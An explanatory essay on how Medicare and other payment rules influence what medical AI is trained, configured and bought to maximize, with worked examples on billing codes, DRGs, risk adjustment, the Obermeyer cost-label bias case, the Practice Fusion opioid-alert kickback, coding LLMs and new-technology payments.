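# How Payment Rules Shape What Medical AI Is Built to Maximize

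## How health care is paid for, and what it means for software to have an objective

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to do part of the work of health care. Some of it reads scans or warns that a patient is getting worse. Much of the rest handles documentation and payment. Ambient scribes listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, coding AI reads the medical record and proposes billing codes, and insurers use software to screen requests for treatment. The buyers of these products are mostly hospitals, clinics and insurers, whose income depends on detailed rules about which services, illnesses and results earn money. These rules give buyers reasons to prefer software that behaves in certain ways, and that behavior can differ from what a patient needs.

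Officials who write payment rules intend them to influence what care is delivered. In the United States, the most important body that writes them is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. When CMS announced its 2027 payment rule for doctors in November 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the government was "changing what Medicare pays for to change what our health system delivers."

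### Four ways to pay for one patient

Mrs. Dunn, an invented patient, is 78 and has type 2 diabetes. She goes to her doctor with a cough and a fever. The doctor finds pneumonia, and she spends four days in hospital. Her payer is whoever pays for care on her behalf, such as Medicare or a private insurer. Her providers are the clinicians, clinics and hospitals that treat her and send the bills. The payer can pay the providers in four main ways, and usually several operate at once.

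Fee-for-service attaches a price to each visit, test or procedure. It still dominates payment for professional services in the United States, according to PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which summarizes a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held with health-system leaders, insurers, developers and officials. The doctor's office reports what it did with a CPT code, a standard billing code for a medical service. For an ordinary visit the code also expresses a visit level: the office grades the visit by the complexity of the medical decisions or by the time it took. Medicare prices each code in relative value units (RVUs), which add together the clinician's work, the cost of running a practice and the cost of malpractice insurance. A conversion factor then turns the units into dollars, as CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*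 (2026) explains:

payment = RVUs (adjusted for local costs) × conversion factor

The conversion factor for most doctors in 2026 is about $33.40. In the American Urological Association's 2026 fee table, a low-complexity office visit for an established patient (code 99213) carries 2.85 units and pays $95.19, while a moderate-complexity visit (99214) carries 4.06 units and pays $135.61. The conversion factor will fall to $32.63 in January 2027 (Blake, 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*), but the gap between the levels will remain.

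Managing Mrs. Dunn's blood sugar as well as her lungs requires her doctor to make more decisions, which may justify billing the higher visit level, which pays another $40.42. Writing "diabetes" on the bill earns nothing by itself. If a clinic bills 10,000 such visits a year and one in ten moves up one level, it collects about $40,000 more. D3Rx, a billing vendor, tells customers that "documenting up" between the two lowest levels adds $35.07 a visit, and calls visit levels "the highest-yield place to get coding right."

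When Mrs. Dunn enters hospital, the doctors who see her still bill by the visit, but the hospital receives one sum for the whole admission, based largely on her diagnosis-related group (DRG). MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how Medicare calculates that sum. The hospital reports a principal diagnosis, meaning the main problem that required the stay, along with up to 24 secondary diagnoses and any procedures. Medicare uses these to place the stay in one of more than 700 groups. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly its patients tend to be compared with all others, and Medicare multiplies a base rate by that weight. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary, gives the base rates since October 1, 2026 as $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital.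 A stay with a weight of 1 therefore earns the hospital about $7,389 before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors.

Pneumonia has three such groups in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026): one for patients with a major complication or accompanying illness, one for patients with a lesser one, and one for patients with neither. For a sense of scale there is an anonymous website that republishes Medicare data from 2023. Its pages *Simple Pneumonia and Pleurisy without CC/MCC*, *Simple Pneumonia and Pleurisy with CC* and *Simple Pneumonia and Pleurisy with MCC* put the average Medicare payment at about $4,100 in the lowest tier, $5,200 to $5,700 in the middle and $8,500 to $9,400 at the top. (The ranges are there because the site gives two different averages for each tier.)

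Mrs. Dunn's uncomplicated diabetes leaves her in the lowest tier, but severe malnutrition would move her to the highest. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports that CMS declined a request to remove severe malnutrition's major status for fiscal year 2027. Adding that diagnosis to her chart can therefore roughly double what the hospital receives. The hospital normally receives nothing extra for another day in bed, so it gains by sending her home sooner. To limit abuse of this incentive, Medicare pays less when a short stay ends in a transfer to another hospital or, for certain groups, to a nursing or rehabilitation facility.

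Under capitation, the payer gives a fixed amount per patient per period instead of paying for each service, and the recipient bears the cost of whatever care follows. The largest American example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients. More than half of all people in Medicare now belong to such plans, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). A flat amount would reward insurers for signing up healthy people and avoiding sick ones, so Medicare applies risk adjustment, raising or lowering the payment according to a risk score summed from each member's recorded diagnoses. Mrs. Dunn's diabetes, which adds nothing to the hospital's payment, raises her insurer's payment for the following year. Ordinary pneumonia does not. Aspiration pneumonia, which comes from inhaling the contents of the mouth or stomach, does fall in a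 payment category, as the coding-training company CCO notes, so a single word in the record can change the payment. Although Medicare pays her insurer by capitation, the insurer may well pay her doctor by the visit and her hospital by the admission.

The fourth method pays for quality or outcomes, usually by adjusting payments made under one of the other methods. Contracts that tie part of payment to measured quality, outcomes or total spending are called value-based contracts. Medicare cuts a hospital's base operating payments by up to 3 percent if too many patients return after treatment for pneumonia or five other conditions. It also withholds 2 percent of those payments from hospitals generally and redistributes the money according to scores that include deaths within 30 days of a pneumonia admission. Mrs. Dunn's recovery therefore earns the hospital no separate fee, but it slightly affects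 the readmission and death rates used to adjust a small percentage of the hospital's Medicare payments. ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare program for chronic conditions that began in July 2026, gives outcomes far more weight. According to PHTI, participants receive half the payment at the start and the rest only if patients reach set results.

Diagnoses affect even the payments that are based on outcomes. Medicare's death and readmission rates are risk-standardized, which means they compare a hospital's results with those expected for patients as sick as the record shows. If the hospital documents Mrs. Dunn's illnesses more fully, the expected rate goes up and the same actual result looks better.

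| Payment method, and who receives it | One more recorded diagnosis | One more visit | One better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service: her doctor's office | Nothing directly; $40.42 if it justifies moving from 99213 to 99214 | $95.19 or $135.61 | Nothing, and perhaps fewer follow-up fees |
| DRG: the hospital | Nothing for uncomplicated diabetes; roughly $4,500 to $5,300 for severe malnutrition | Nothing for another bedside visit | No bonus; the hospital keeps what a shorter stay saves |
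| Capitation with risk adjustment: her insurer | A higher payment next year, if the diagnosis counts toward the risk score | Nothing; the insurer bears the cost | No bonus; the insurer keeps what she no longer needs in care |
| Quality payment: the hospital | A higher expected rate of death or return, which flatters the score | Nothing directly; a return to hospital counts against it | A slightly better rate, which can affect a few percent of base payments |

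### Trained objective, operating goal and selection pressure

A thermostat's objective is simply its set point, but the "objective" of a machine-learning product can mean at least three things, and different people control them.

The first is the trained objective, the quantity that the training procedure raises or lowers, including the label that the model learns to predict. Suppose a developer builds coding AI from a million old hospital records. For each record and each possible billing code, let y be 1 if the hospital billed that code and 0 if it did not, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to the code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower the average of

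−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This quantity is close to zero when p is close to y, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty in the wrong answer. The formula contains no dollar amounts, but y stands for what hospitals billed under payment rules. A model with low error will therefore reproduce the habits of the hospitals' coders, whether they reported malnutrition whenever a chart could be made to support it or overlooked real cases.

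An operating goal is what the organization running a system tunes, prompts and judges it for. The language model inside an ambient scribe learned to predict text before any clinic bought the scribe. A clinic's managers can then instruct the scribe to write a short note that the next doctor can read easily, or to describe every chronic condition in the terms billing codes require. They can judge it by the typing time it saves or by the average billing level of the visits it documents. Even with the same underlying model, these choices could change Mrs. Dunn's note and the bill based on it.

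Selection pressure is the effect of money on which products companies build and which ones customers buy and keep, regardless of what each product was trained to do. PHTI gives an example from Mass General Brigham, a nonprofit hospital system in Massachusetts. It developed a program in which patients measured their blood pressure at home, algorithms guided their treatment, and pharmacists supervised the staff without clinical licenses who worked with them. The results were promising, but the program was hard to expand, partly because of the investment it needed and partly because there was no sustainable way to get paid for it. A clinic that depends on visit fees loses income when software makes visits unnecessary. One clinician at the workshop complained that reviewing remote data takes time that could go to a "higher-impact (and billable) patient visit."

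TechTarget's *Innovation interrupted* describes a similar hesitation over hospital software. Cybil Roehrenbeck, who directs an industry coalition, told the outlet that health systems hold back from AI tools when payment for them may lapse, as Medicare's add-on payments for new technology do within three years. Her members would profit from longer payment, and the PHTI workshop collected opinions, so neither source measures how strong the pressure is. Other evidence suggests that payment is only one of several influences. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organizations with contracts that reward them for holding down total spending. Only a third had adopted digital tools for a common chronic condition, and those adopters used the tools alongside traditional care. Providers must pay to retrain staff and redesign work immediately, while the savings come later and others may share them. Most providers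 also deal with several payers, each with its own rules, and can hardly run their clinics differently for each one.

A single product can have a different objective in each of the three senses. A developer may train a model to predict a clinical outcome, whether a patient will return to hospital. Nurses may use the predictions to decide whom to call after discharge, and the hospital may have bought the model because of the 3 percent penalty.

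### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All four payment methods rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. Visit levels stand in for a doctor's effort, and recorded complications for the cost of looking after a sick patient. Payers can change the proxies they choose. Until October 1, 2026, Medicare treated homelessness as a complication that could move a hospital stay to a better-paid tier. It then stopped doing so for ten codes covering homelessness and poor or unstable housing, which are listed in AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026). If Mrs. Dunn had been living in a shelter, with no other complication on her chart, her hospital would have received the middle pneumonia rate if she went home on September 30 and the lowest rate a day later. According to HFMA, CMS argued that extra payment should depend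 on the treatment of a medical condition and not on a patient's social circumstances. Some commenters agreed that the codes were "an imperfect proxy." Many others wanted to keep them because unhoused patients take more resources to care for.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular general form, that a measure loses its value as a measure when people start aiming at it.

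Severe malnutrition shows how this could work in a hospital. The diagnosis earns a high payment because patients who have it cost more to treat, and that payment gives hospitals a reason to look harder for it. They will find some real cases they used to miss, but they may also stretch the label to cover milder ones. As the milder cases accumulate, the average patient with the diagnosis becomes less sick, and the code becomes a weaker predictor of cost. CMS corrects for some of this by recalculating its weights every year, but it uses claims from two years earlier, according to HFMA. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how fast or how far a proxy decays, so estimating that requires evidence about the particular payment.

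Payment rules may supply the objective of medical software to some extent in any of the three senses, and each sense calls for different evidence. Labels and training data are evidence about the trained objective; instructions, settings and performance targets, about the operating goal; and sales, prices and abandoned products, about selection pressure. A rise in billed severity after a clinic installs a scribe would be compatible with any of the three. It could also occur because the clinic's doctors had previously been too busy to write everything down.

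## Five ways a payment rule gets into software

A payment rule can influence software through people's decisions at five points. A developer has to choose what a model learns to predict. Somebody has to decide what the finished product shows a doctor and when. Engineers can write the billing rules into a system that assigns codes. A vendor can tie its fee to what the customer collects. The vendor or the customer can also keep adjusting the software according to which claims payers accept. The evidence for these five is very uneven.

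### The training label

Many health systems run care-management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest need. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer must choose a substitute that they do record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed the effects of choosing cost in a widely used product.

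The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely see. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the program, and doctors were prompted to consider those above the 55th.

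Write R for the score, C for the next year's cost and H for the number of active chronic illnesses, with E meaning an average. The researchers found that

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar medical spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and received worse treatment once they reached it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate how sick they were. The researchers simulated a fair version by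 replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

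| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using the last label selects nearly twice as many Black patients as using the first, though any of the three would have seemed defensible to designers. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the program had drawn at random from patients with similar scores.

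Payment rules may have influenced the choice to predict cost. All the patients were covered by risk-based contracts, a kind of value-based contract in which the health system bears part of the cost when spending runs high. Expensive patients are a financial problem for such a buyer, so a forecast of spending is useful whether or not it tracks illness. An earlier conference abstract of the same research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), explicitly attributes the choice of label to the difference between what private organizations want and what society wants. The journal article is more cautious, noting that costs are easy to find in claims data, that sicker people do cost more on average, and that academics, nonprofit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Convenience alone might have produced the same label. Whatever the developer's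 motives, the label still depends on payment, because total spending is a sum of payments and a patient who needed care but never got it is recorded as having low costs.

Optum, the manufacturer, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to put a better label into a future version of the product, but that doesn't establish that hospitals received one. In a statement that the AI Incident Database preserves, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading." It said the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the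 most important being the doctor's expertise, but the enrollment figures make that a weak defense.

Later researchers have used the case for further tests. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared Black and White patients in the high-risk group by a different statistical measure. It found a clear difference when the group was defined by cost, but no significant difference when it was defined by chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined the related problem of which risk factors to include in a model whose label is already biased.

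### Settings and prompts

Changing what a finished product does can be much easier than changing a label, which requires retraining the model. The most thoroughly documented example is a crime committed by Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic records software to doctors' offices. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) describes how the company solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion pitched the alert as a good return on investment.

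The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer of OxyContin. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) reconstructs the alert from court documents. The alert first advised the doctor to record a pain score, then displayed a questionnaire about the severity of the pain. A menu of treatments appeared if the patient scored four or higher twice within four months or had a chronic pain diagnosis. The menu included opioid therapy for every patient, even those whose pain was mild enough to treat in other ways. A programmer could write this logic in a few lines. Between July 2016 and spring 2019, the alert appeared more than 230 million times.

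Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with doctors of the same specialties in the same areas who used other products. While the alert was running, the Practice Fusion doctors had 5.9 percent more Medicare claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison would predict, or roughly 0.8 more claims per doctor per year. After the alert was removed, the difference grew to 11.6 percent. Opioid prescribing was falling everywhere in these years, so the alert slowed a decline. Practice Fusion's doctors went from an average of 16.2 such claims a year before the alert to 9.5 in 2019 to 2021, while the other doctors went from 17.5 to 8.7.

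Doctors had chosen their own software, so the study was not randomized. Still, prescribing in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the alert, and prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert did not promote, showed no significant change. The more troubling finding is that the effect persisted even among doctors who had moved to a new place or employer and were seeing new patients, which suggests that the alert had changed their habits.

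Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme under a deferred prosecution agreement. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, which remain allegations. Purdue pleaded guilty later in 2020. *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, records the Purdue chairman's admission that one purpose of the prompt was to raise sales and that the company knew such payments were unlawful.

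A kickback differs from a payment rule in who pays and who can see the terms. Purdue sold drugs rather than paying for care, and it secretly paid the software company while doctors took the alert for neutral medical advice. Medicare pays the people who deliver care, under published rules that apply to every provider. A rule may reward a poor proxy, but doctors, auditors and rival vendors can read it. Both, however, can lead someone who could profit from a doctor's decision to change the software settings that influence it, which changes the software's operating goal without new training. A clinic manager does this by configuring an ambient scribe to look for well-paid diagnoses, which is lawful so long as the diagnoses are real and the record supports them.

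Lawful payments also helped make this possible. From 2011 Medicare paid doctors up to $44,000 each for using certified electronic records, which is why many of them had the software. ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* notes that records software must include decision-support features. Federal money and rules had thus created the space for advice on doctors' screens that Purdue bought.

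The case of Complete Health, a medical group that treated Medicare Advantage patients, is closer to ordinary billing. According to the Department of Justice, the group prompted doctors to add diagnoses even when the record did not justify them. Medicare then paid the patients' insurers more, and the insurers passed part of the money to the group. Complete Health agreed to pay $14.1 million to settle the claims. The published payment rule already made the diagnoses valuable, so nobody needed to bribe a vendor.

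### Models that assign codes

Developers build the payment rule openly into medical coding AI, because the software's whole job is to apply it. One example is ProFees, an Oracle system that picks the visit level for a doctor's bill. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

The official coding guidelines grade medical decisions on three elements: the problems the doctor addressed, the data the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment or of further tests. Each can be straightforward, low, moderate or high. The visit as a whole gets the highest level that at least two of the three elements reach, which is the same as the middle value:

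visit level = median(problems, data, risk)

Mrs. Dunn's doctor found pneumonia at an office visit. Because she had a fever, her illness can count as an acute illness with systemic symptoms, which is a moderate problem. If the doctor ordered two tests, the data element is low. The decision to send her to hospital carries high risk. The median of moderate, low and high is moderate, so the clinic bills code 99214. If the note had described the same pneumonia as a threat to life, the problem element would also have been high, and the clinic would have billed the top level, at a higher price, for the same care.

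ProFees goes through these steps:

1. A language model reads the note and identifies the type of visit.
2. The software searches a database for the three most similar earlier visits, together with reasoning that human coders have checked.
3. The language model uses these examples and the guidelines to grade each of the three elements.
4. Further prompts make the model review its own grades against checklists of common mistakes.
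5. The system does the grading three times in parallel and takes a majority vote on each element.
6. Ordinary rule-based code applies the two-out-of-three rule and looks up the billing code.

Oracle's team used a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining it, so the objective came from the instructions and examples, and from the standard the team used to adjust them. The published prompt template describes the model's role as ensuring "compliance, accuracy, and proper reimbursement." A customer with access to that prompt could change thousands of bills by adding a sentence about how to handle doubtful cases. Even minor programming choices can push bills up or down. When the three votes on an element all differ, ProFees takes the first in sorted order, which is the lowest. The team chose this rule to make results repeatable, but it also biases close calls slightly downward.

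A payment rule can enter software through the choice of what counts as a right answer. Each visit in the hospital data already had two codes, one from the doctor and one from a professional coder, whose choice went on the bill. Oracle's team treated neither as the truth and asked an in-house expert to code the visits again. On the 117 visits used for development, the expert agreed with the professional coder only 44 percent of the time. The team used the expert's codes to tune the prompts and to score the system, ProFees, on 99 further visits. ProFees beat a commercial rule-based product by 36.85 percentage points and the best single prompt by 4.73, but the team did not publish the absolute scores. Some of the large margin over the commercial product may reflect how well ProFees had learned one expert's reading of the rules, although Nassar and colleagues report the same overall pattern on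 visits where the expert and the professional coder agreed.

The scoring counts only exact matches, so it penalizes a code one level too high the same as a code one level too low. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that systematic overcoding brings short-term gain with legal risk, while undercoding loses revenue, but they leave these effects out of the metric. Imagine two systems that each code 8,000 of 10,000 office visits correctly, so both are 80 percent accurate. One makes errors equally in both directions between 99213 and 99214, and the clinic's income stays where it should be. The other errs only upward, and the clinic collects an extra 2,000 × $40.42, or $80,840.

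When developers fine-tune systems that assign diagnosis codes, the error measure also does not distinguish an invented illness from a missed one. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, trained a small language model on 67 notes that experts had coded. Training lowered the same kind of error measure as in the earlier coding AI example, but the labels were the experts' codes rather than what hospitals had billed. The best version of this training raised the model's score on a standard accuracy measure from 40.6 to 56.9 out of 100. Yuan and colleagues' more detailed prompts also included a principle that coders call MEAT, which says that the note should show that the doctor monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition. This instruction discourages padding, provided that the notes are honest.

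An objective can match the payment rule even more closely for hospital payment groups (DRGs), because the official "grouper" that assigns them is already a computer program. Pitkäranta (2025), in *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models*, describes earlier work in which researchers trained a language model on 236,000 hospital stays to predict each stay's DRG. In another project, DRG-Sapphire, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores depended on the grouping rules, so the payment rule was almost literally part of the training objective.

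Engineers can treat the two kinds of error differently. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a checker that approves a claimed service only if the model can quote supporting words from the record. They counted false acceptances separately from overall accuracy. For one of four models, false acceptances fell from 14 of 36 test cases when the model decided alone to 5 with the checker. Another model made no false acceptances either way, but it got 28 cases right with the checker instead of 35. The cases were synthetic and few, but they show that a stricter check can turn away some legitimate bills. A hospital that wants to collect everything it is owed may prefer a different balance from the one its payer would choose.

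### The vendor's fee

Software can match codes accurately and still become biased over time, because the vendor decides which errors to fix first, and its fee influences that decision. In the simplest contract, the customer pays a flat subscription, so the vendor earns the same in a given year regardless of what the customer bills. The vendor may also take a share of the revenue the software adds, or guarantee a minimum return and refund the fee if the return falls short.

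Suppose a clinic buys coding AI that finds 1,000 office visits a year billed at 99213 when they should have been billed at 99214. Correcting them is worth $40,420. The table compares three invented contracts: a $24,000 subscription, a 20 percent share of net added revenue, and a $24,000 fee that is fully refunded if added revenue stays below $48,000.

| What the software does in a year | Added revenue | Subscription | 20 percent share | Guaranteed return |
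|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 1,000 underbilled visits | $40,420 | $24,000 | $8,084 | $0 |
| Also lowers 500 overbilled visits | $20,210 | $24,000 | $4,042 | $0 |
| Raises the 1,000, plus 500 visits without support | $60,630 | $24,000 | $12,126 | $24,000 |

A vendor paid a share of revenue loses money when it corrects bills that were too high and gains when it raises bills that were right. The guarantee puts more pressure on the vendor near the threshold, where the 500 unsupported codes determine whether it gets the full fee or nothing. Once revenue has passed the threshold, further upcoding earns that vendor nothing more. The subscription fee doesn't vary with revenue, but at renewal the customer may compare the price with the revenue the software brought in. Vendors that work for insurers can have contracts that reward the opposite, paying them a share of the spending they help avoid.

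Contract terms of this kind rarely become public, but a lawsuit exposed one set. Independent Health, an insurer, created a company called DxID to look for additional diagnoses in the records of Medicare Advantage patients. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, summarizes the government's allegation that DxID charged nothing upfront and kept 20 percent of "actual proven recoveries." Under those terms, DxID had to prove only that Medicare had paid more, not that the patient had the disease. In its complaint, the Department of Justice also alleges that DxID went back over charts that providers and insurers had often already reviewed several times, and asked doctors to add diagnoses to their notes after the fact.

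The whistleblower was Teresa Ross, who oversaw audits of such claims at another insurer that used DxID. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Independent Health to pay up to $98 million in settlement*, Ross and a physician colleague checked 117 of the charts and agreed with only 27 of the codes, or 23 percent. Ross said the contract created "an odd incentive" for the vendor's staff. Her audit is not neutral evidence, because she was the accuser, and the case was settled without a trial. The Department of Justice reports that Independent Health will pay $34.5 million under the settlement, and possibly up to $63.5 million more. DxID had closed in 2021.

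DxID's business was chart review, and the allegations don't depend on AI. The same fee would work faster if it were attached to coding AI, because a vendor can loosen a threshold in its software for every customer overnight, while a human reviewer stretches a definition one chart at a time. The fee would therefore influence which versions of the software the vendor keeps.

### Feedback from paid and denied claims

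After a provider sends a bill, the payer accepts it, reduces it or refuses it. A developer could use those decisions as labels and train software to find the bill that brings in the most money. The payer's decisions on individual claims would then define the software's objective.

The arithmetic shows why this differs from learning an expert's codes. Assume that a payer always accepts 99213, at $95.19, and accepts 99214, at $135.61, with probability q. If a refused claim pays nothing, the higher code brings in more on average whenever

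q × $135.61 > $95.19

that is, whenever q is above about 70 percent. If the payer responds to a doubtful 99214 by downcoding it to 99213 instead of refusing it, the higher code never pays less, however weak the case for it. Whether the visit deserved the code does not enter into either calculation. Audits, penalties and the labor of appeals would change the sums, but only if somebody put them in.

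There is good evidence that developers train models on payment records of some kind. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied learned from the amounts in insurance claims, and the model in Pitkäranta's account learned which payment groups hospitals had recorded. The coding systems described above did not learn from payers' decisions to pay or refuse claims. Nassar and colleagues had the codes from the final bills but chose an expert's judgment over them. One practical reason they give for not scoring ProFees on revenue is that income depends on much besides the visit level, including each payer's rules, the completeness of the bill and the quality of the notes. A model would learn nothing true about a visit's complexity from a claim refused over a missing form.

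Marketing claims cannot show whether a payment rule has changed a model's trained objective. A vendor that says its software "learns from denials" might mean that it retrains a model on refused claims, that an employee reads the refusals and writes a new rule, or that the product displays them on a chart. Only retraining would change the trained objective. To tell which the vendor means, a buyer would need to know what data, if any, went into retraining and what the developer counted as success.

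### Which route is most direct

A payment rule sets the objective most directly in models that assign codes, because it defines the correct answer. In DRG-Sapphire, it also generates the training score. Feedback from claims would rank second, or perhaps first, if a vendor could be shown to train on it, because the payer's decision would be the label, with no expert in between. A cost label is less direct. It is made up of payments, but a developer still has to choose it and could choose chronic conditions instead without any change in the law. With settings and prompts, the rule gives managers a motive, but they choose the settings and prompts themselves. The vendor's fee is the least direct, because it acts on the company and affects the software only through many separate business decisions.

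How directly a payment rule gets into software doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does. A coding model that follows the rules exactly may just produce correct bills, while Practice Fusion's menu, a simple setting that someone paid for, left doctors prescribing more opioids years after it was gone.

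## Payment for each use of an algorithm: billing codes and add-on payments

The software described so far affects how much providers earn from visits and diagnoses. Payers sometimes also pay for the use of an algorithm itself, so a clinic or hospital can bill when a program analyzes a patient's scan or photograph, much as it would for a blood test. These payments can influence mainly which products hospitals buy, how often they run them and, according to some economists, how good developers make them. They can't alter what an existing model has learned.

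### How an algorithm becomes billable

Mrs. Dunn's diabetes can damage her retinas, so she should have her eyes checked regularly. Only 30 to 60 percent of Medicare patients with diabetes get this screening, as Parikh and Helmchen report in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022). Her primary care clinic could photograph her retinas and run the pictures through IDx-DR, a Digital Diagnostics program that checks them for disease without an eye specialist. Four decisions determine whether the clinic can collect a fee for this.

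The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize the program before a company can sell it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices through June 2026, and that many of them reached the market with little or no published clinical evaluation. FDA authorization does not require anyone to pay for a device.

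The clinic also needs a CPT code that describes the service. The American Medical Association (AMA), which owns the code set, issues Category I codes for established services and temporary Category III codes for newer ones. The AMA also sorts AI by how much of the work it does. Assistive software points out relevant data, augmentative software measures or analyzes them, and autonomous software reaches a conclusion by itself. IDx-DR is autonomous, and clinics bill for it under a Category I code, 92229. Category III codes are worth much less to a vendor because they don't guarantee payment and their conversion to Category I is slow and uneven. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* gives the example of 0932T, which since January 2025 has described the detection of heart failure by AI from ultrasound video.

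Medicare then has to set a rate. Relative value units don't suit software well because they mainly reflect clinicians' work and office costs. CMS has historically treated the cost of tools that play no part in medical decisions, such as ambient scribes, as overhead that it does not pay for separately. Adida and Dai explain in *Provider Payment Models for Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) that after complaints, CMS adopted temporary workarounds, setting rates for AI services to match those for similar services.

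The last decision is coverage, or whether the payer agrees to pay for this service for this patient. Medicare doesn't cover everything that has a code. Parikh and Helmchen note that providers may use the codes for remote retinal screening only to detect retinopathy, not to monitor it. If Mrs. Dunn already had the disease, her clinic couldn't claim the fee for running the same program on the same kind of photograph.

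CMS is now trying to replace some of this patchwork. In July 2026 it proposed a hospital outpatient category called "software as a medical service" for clinical software that uses algorithms to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, from Becker's, describes it as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure. As a first step, CMS proposed to put such software in its new technology payment groups, which exist for services too new to price from past claims, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Medicare did this in 2017 for HeartFlow's heart scan analysis software, paying $1,450.50 a test. *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, describes the measures as interim and says CMS promised a fuller plan for the following year.

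CMS issued the final 2027 outpatient rule on November 3 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognized software as a medical service in a payment rule that month. But there is still no single route to payment, and officials are still asking the industry how to value some of these services. In its summary of the proposed 2027 physician rule, the Endocrine Society read several new government codes as a sign that CMS might move away from the AMA's process.

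### The add-on payment for new technology

Because CMS calculates DRG weights from old claims, a new device adds to a hospital's costs before it can show up in those weights. Congress therefore created the New Technology Add-on Payment (NTAP) in 2000. ACR, the American College of Radiology, describes three tests that a technology must pass:

- It must be new, which usually means within two or three years of FDA approval or market introduction, and not substantially similar to something that already exists.
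- The cases in which hospitals use it must be expensive enough that the DRG payment is inadequate.
- It must be a substantial clinical improvement over existing services.

Medicare then calculates the payment for each stay separately:

add-on = 65% × the smaller of (cost of the stay − DRG payment) and (cost of the technology)

Medicare makes no add-on payment if the hospital stay costs no more than the DRG payment. Medicare takes the technology's cost from the manufacturer's own application. Because Medicare pays 65 percent, the hospital carries some of the financial risk.

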